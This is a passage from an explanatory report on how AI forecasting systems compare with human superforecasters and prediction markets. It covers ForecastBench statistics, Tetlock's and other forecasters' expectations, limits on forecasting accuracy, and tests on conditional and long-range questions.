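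A Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, supports the same conclusion on a narrow subject. An AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says that superforecasters beat the market on these decisions, for instance by staying at 100% before the September 2025 cut while the market was in the low 90s. The advantage on that question was tiny, because forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064.

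### Who beats the market

ForecastBench has hundreds of entries, so some will look better than they are through luck. Dominus, a pseudonymous author, tested for this in August 2026 by comparing 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price. For each entry, Dominus repeatedly drew random samples from its questions to see how much its average lead or deficit varied.

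Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. Before the correction, only two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had 95% intervals entirely on the better side of the market. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that they might have had no true advantage or disadvantage, and about two of those would be expected to have such an interval by chance alone.

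Dominus describes this as a test against the price that forecasters were shown, but the scores use the price on the due date. That price is about ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843, so it is a hard standard for anyone who had only the older price. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than copying the older price would have, though Dominus did not test whether each lead was larger than chance would produce.

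Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without it, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system in July because it led the market ranking, and many of the outcomes that put it there are also in Dominus's data, so some of its lead is probably luck. However, an earlier Cassi system was already tied for second in January, so the company's good results do not depend on one entry.

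The data cannot show whether Cassi or the superforecasters are better. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better, a difference of 0.0047. The 95% intervals mostly overlap, running from 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi and from 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters. FutureSearch needed about 1,800 shared questions to measure a difference between two of its own systems to within about 0.003. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and Cassi answered none of them.

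### Why the superforecasters' score fell

In April 2026 Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their advantage over the market had not changed.

The change came from the average difficulty that the institute adds back to everyone's score. As more questions resolved, the market's own average Brier score rose by 37%, which Dominus worked out from the published scores:

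| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The same process probably explains much of the fall in their overall index from 70.6 to 68.9.

It does not explain how Cassi overtook them, because the institute adds the same amount to every forecaster's adjusted Brier score. The AI system that scored 75.8 in April was slightly worse than the market. If it had trailed the market by the same margin in August, it would have scored about 71.8, almost five points below Cassi's new system.

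The rising average affects how large a lead appears. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's Brier score on market questions was about 50% higher than the superforecasters'. With the August average, the same difference in accuracy would have made the AI system's score about 33% higher.

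## What Tetlock and other forecasters expect of AI

Tetlock has commented publicly on three separate claims: that AI will match superforecasters, that it will surpass them, and that people working with AI will beat either alone. He made the last claim long before the other two.

### Tetlock's statements from 2015 to 2026

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner published *Superforecasting* in 2015, before language models could compete in forecasting tournaments. They expected computers to displace some human judgment, but thought that people and computers together would often do best. They compared this to freestyle chess, in which players may consult a chess program and sometimes overrule it. In an early 2026 post, *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Gardner still suspects that this is right but admits he may be biased. Chess is a less encouraging comparison now, because the best programs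 are so strong that a human partner rarely helps.

Tetlock commented again after the 2024 silicon crowd study, in which a group of language models roughly matched a crowd of tournament entrants. In undated comments to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online magazine, he called this a paradigm shift and said that AI predictions "aren't just matching human expertise". That went further than the study, which did not test experts. But he also pointed out that the study's human participants were not elite forecasters, and called superforecasters "a challenge the LLMs have yet to beat". The July 2024 ForecastBench experiment supports that remark, since the superforecasters clearly beat every model.

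In late 2025 or early 2026, Tetlock wrote an essay for Bloomberg about the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of AI experts. He argued that the debate about AI needs precise predictions instead of overconfident proclamations, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The latest relevant comment seems to be one Tetlock made at a conference in June 2026. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports that he said it was strange to work so hard on improving human judgment when "AI may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans". The month before, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions, but the superforecasters still led overall.

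This remark covers both matching and surpassing, but gives no date or probability for either. That is vague for Tetlock, who at the same event criticised experts for hiding behind phrases such as "a distinct possibility". He does not seem to have commented publicly on the July 2026 parity claim or said recently whether people still add anything to the best AI forecasts.

### Whether people improve AI forecasts

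In 2024 Tetlock, Schoenegger, Karger and two other researchers tested whether a language model could help people forecast. The 991 participants answered six questions and could consult an assistant. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, told to follow superforecasters' methods. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). The control group had an older model that gave no direct help with forecasting.

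According to the blog post *An update on the status of superforecasting* (2025), two GPT-4 assistants, one good and one deliberately poor, improved forecasters' accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. Without one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Weaker forecasters did not benefit disproportionately.

Even the poor assistant helped, which suggests that good advice was only part of the benefit. People may have picked up useful facts from it while ignoring its overconfidence, or thought harder because they had something to argue with. The experiment is evidence that AI helps ordinary people forecast. But it did not include superforecasters or compare people using AI with AI alone, so it doesn't show whether people can improve on AI's own forecasts.

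The silicon crowd study came closer to testing that. Showing the models the human crowd's forecast improved their accuracy by between 17% and 28%, but simply averaging the human and AI forecasts worked better still. The reason is that, for any two forecasts of the same event:

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4

Suppose an AI system has a Brier score of 0.100 and its forecasts always differ from a human forecaster's by 10 percentage points. The last term is then 0.1² / 4 = 0.0025. If the person also scores 0.100, the average of the two forecasts scores 0.0975, better than either. If the person scores 0.105, the average scores 0.100, the same as the AI system alone. If the person is less accurate than that, the average is less accurate than the AI system alone.

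People can therefore still be useful once AI forecasts slightly better than they do, as long as they disagree with it often enough. Giving the AI forecast more weight would keep people useful for longer. It is unclear how much they add to the best systems of 2026, because ForecastBench and FutureEval compare people with AI and do not test the two combined.

### When forecasters expected AI to catch up

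Other people have been more willing than Tetlock to give dates. Bastani and colleagues began their October 2025 post by describing a podcast on which Nate Silver, known for election forecasts, and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed. A month later Toby Shevlane, who runs the forecasting company Mantic, made a bolder prediction in an interview with de Neufville. In February 2026 the institute published a survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the results.

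| Who | When they said it | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | by October 2025 | AI matches top forecasters in 1 to 2 years |
| Nate Silver | by October 2025 | AI matches top forecasters in 10 to 15 years |
| Toby Shevlane | November 2025 | within months, no longer clear that AI is behind professionals |
| Median superforecaster | February 2026 | AI beats the ForecastBench human score by 2028 |
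| Median expert | February 2026 | the same by 2030 |
| Median member of the public | February 2026 | the same by 2033 |

Cowen's prediction was much closer than Silver's, at least if both meant tests like these, because the ForecastBench scores were almost level within a year. Shevlane had a product to sell but was also right. In the FutureEval tournament that began in January 2026, the professionals' lead over the bots was no longer statistically significant.

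The survey dates are harder to judge, because the best AI system was still 0.1 points short in September. The median superforecaster's date of 2028 could still be about right, but 2030 and 2033 look too late. At the start of the year, the institute's trend line pointed to November 2026, so most respondents must have expected progress to slow. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI", because it would take excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident.

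People who study AI progress have often underestimated it. In the institute's previous survey, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 put only a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year, and AI then solved one.

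Unusually, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on the ForecastBench question. The institute called the superforecasters "the most bullish group", but Good Judgment objects that many of those who gave early dates also said the milestone would prove little. Both descriptions can be true, because a superforecaster who thinks the test favours AI has good reason to expect an early AI win and to be unimpressed by it.

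Many of the respondents' doubts were about the old human forecasts and the large share of data-heavy questions. Good Judgment quotes another objection, that AI gets so many attempts that one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If ten independent systems each had a 10% chance of a lucky win, at least one would win about 65% of the time. Real entries are less independent because they share questions and often use the same models. The objection is a good reason to discount the first system to narrowly beat the superforecasters, but it is less convincing when systems from several companies all score close to them, as they did in July.

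### Whether accuracy has a ceiling

AI could level off just above the best human forecasters or go far beyond them. We can't tell from the Brier Index which is more likely. Nobody can reach 100 on events that are partly random, so the gap between the superforecasters' score of 68.9 and 100 overstates how much room there is to improve. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even a forecaster who knows this has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on it, rather than a perfect 0.

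Daniel Reeves argues that top human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. In a 2010 study that Reeves co-authored, the typical error of prediction markets was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football games, and 6% smaller for film revenues. If people with money at stake could improve so little on a simple model, there may not have been much more that anyone could predict.

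Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, giving about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games unusually hard to predict. Professionals on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the markets in the football data beat it by only 0.04.

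Reeves and the other researchers anticipated part of this objection. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, and the market's errors were still only about 4% smaller than those of a model based on win-loss records. And the Metaculus figure mainly shows that geopolitical questions include more easy ones. It doesn't measure how much professionals are still missing.

Alexander estimates the limit from three comparisons with other fields, such as how far the best chess programs are ahead of the best human players. If a market put an event at 50% and the event was going to happen, AI at the three resulting limits would on average put it at 54%, 56% or 62%. Alexander admits that some of the maths is rough, and there is no particular reason why forecasting should resemble chess. Still, on these estimates, even AI far better than any superforecaster might move most forecasts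 by only a few points.

Betting profits could be more direct evidence that the best forecasts can still be improved. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports meeting a founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes the story. But a trader can make money from a few badly priced markets without being more accurate overall, and founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it.

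### Conditional and long-range questions

Even if AI matches superforecasters on ordinary questions, it may not match them on conditional questions, which matter most for decisions. For example, a government usually wants to know what will happen if it adopts a policy. Alexander reports that the institute tested conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that AI did significantly worse on them, apparently because the models did not entirely understand the concept. The researchers Alexander spoke to think AI still trails top superforecasters on these questions and expect it to improve gradually.

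Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. Unemployment may be likely to rise if a central bank cuts interest rates, because central banks tend to cut rates when the economy is already weakening. That does not mean the cut causes unemployment. To estimate the cut's effect, a forecaster has to compare two futures that differ only in that decision, and only one of them will happen.

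Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later. The researchers can then copy the saved game, change one thing and continue playing to find the answer to a what-if question.

In one pilot using the game Freeciv, they switched a civilization's government to a republic. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the questions were worded conditionally but nothing in the game had changed. When the government did change, its score rose to 0.360, much worse than always saying 50%. This suggests that the model could handle the conditional wording but not the consequences of the change. However, the pilot was small and used an older model, and forecasting skill in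 Freeciv may not carry over to real governments.

The game also gives an early indication of how well models forecast further ahead. Across nine models, the average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns away, peaked at 0.287 for events 150 turns away and was 0.264 at 210 turns. The later scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, so the models were too confident about events they could not foresee. Models also estimated an amount that a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, and about half the distant outcomes fell below it.

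These results don't show that people would do better. Only ten people took part in the human pilot, and their combined forecasts were about as accurate as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Gardner thinks superforecasters lose their advantage over coin-flipping when forecasting a year or two ahead, and that AI may extend this horizon somewhat. Lee and colleagues also suggest replaying the same game many times to see how often each outcome occurs. The frequencies would approximate the true probabilities, making it possible to measure the ceiling on accuracy that Reeves and Alexander disagree about, at least within the game.

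### Judgment when data are sparse

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, expects people to keep an advantage where data is scarce and conditions are changing. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, told the New York Times that in such conditions "machines are backward looking by definition". In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures traders increasingly expected the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

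That is a good example of people beating a market, but it doesn't include an AI forecast. Good Judgment argues that an AI system that relies on market prices would have followed the market. This may be true of some systems, but the best ones on ForecastBench have done better than they would have by copying prices. People also learn from the past, so Hatch's objection applies to them too. The company already uses AI to write questions and reports, and says it always keeps people involved in client work. Gardner describes Good Judgment as Tetlock's company, but its posts are not statements by Tetlock.

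In July 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with top human forecasters on social and political questions, and doubted that the models could produce original insights. By August 2026, de Neufville thought the models were close to human performance, partly because they had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

De Neufville now thinks that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. AI can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week, so it has less need to rely on judgment. For one question, a system from Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

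De Neufville works with Preseen and so also has a commercial interest in this argument. The examples show how AI can find obscure information, but they don't address Good Judgment's point about cases where the information doesn't exist. De Neufville acknowledges that AI systems still make mistakes with probability, miss connections and are sometimes overconfident, though human forecasters have the same faults.

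People may have reasons to keep forecasting even if AI becomes more accurate. Gardner expects that when good answers are easy to get, the rare skill will be asking the right questions. On 1 September 2001, a forecast of the chance of a major terrorist attack in the United States would have been very low and not much use, but asking for one would have drawn attention to a danger few people were considering. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. Reading an AI system's forecast may not have the same effect.
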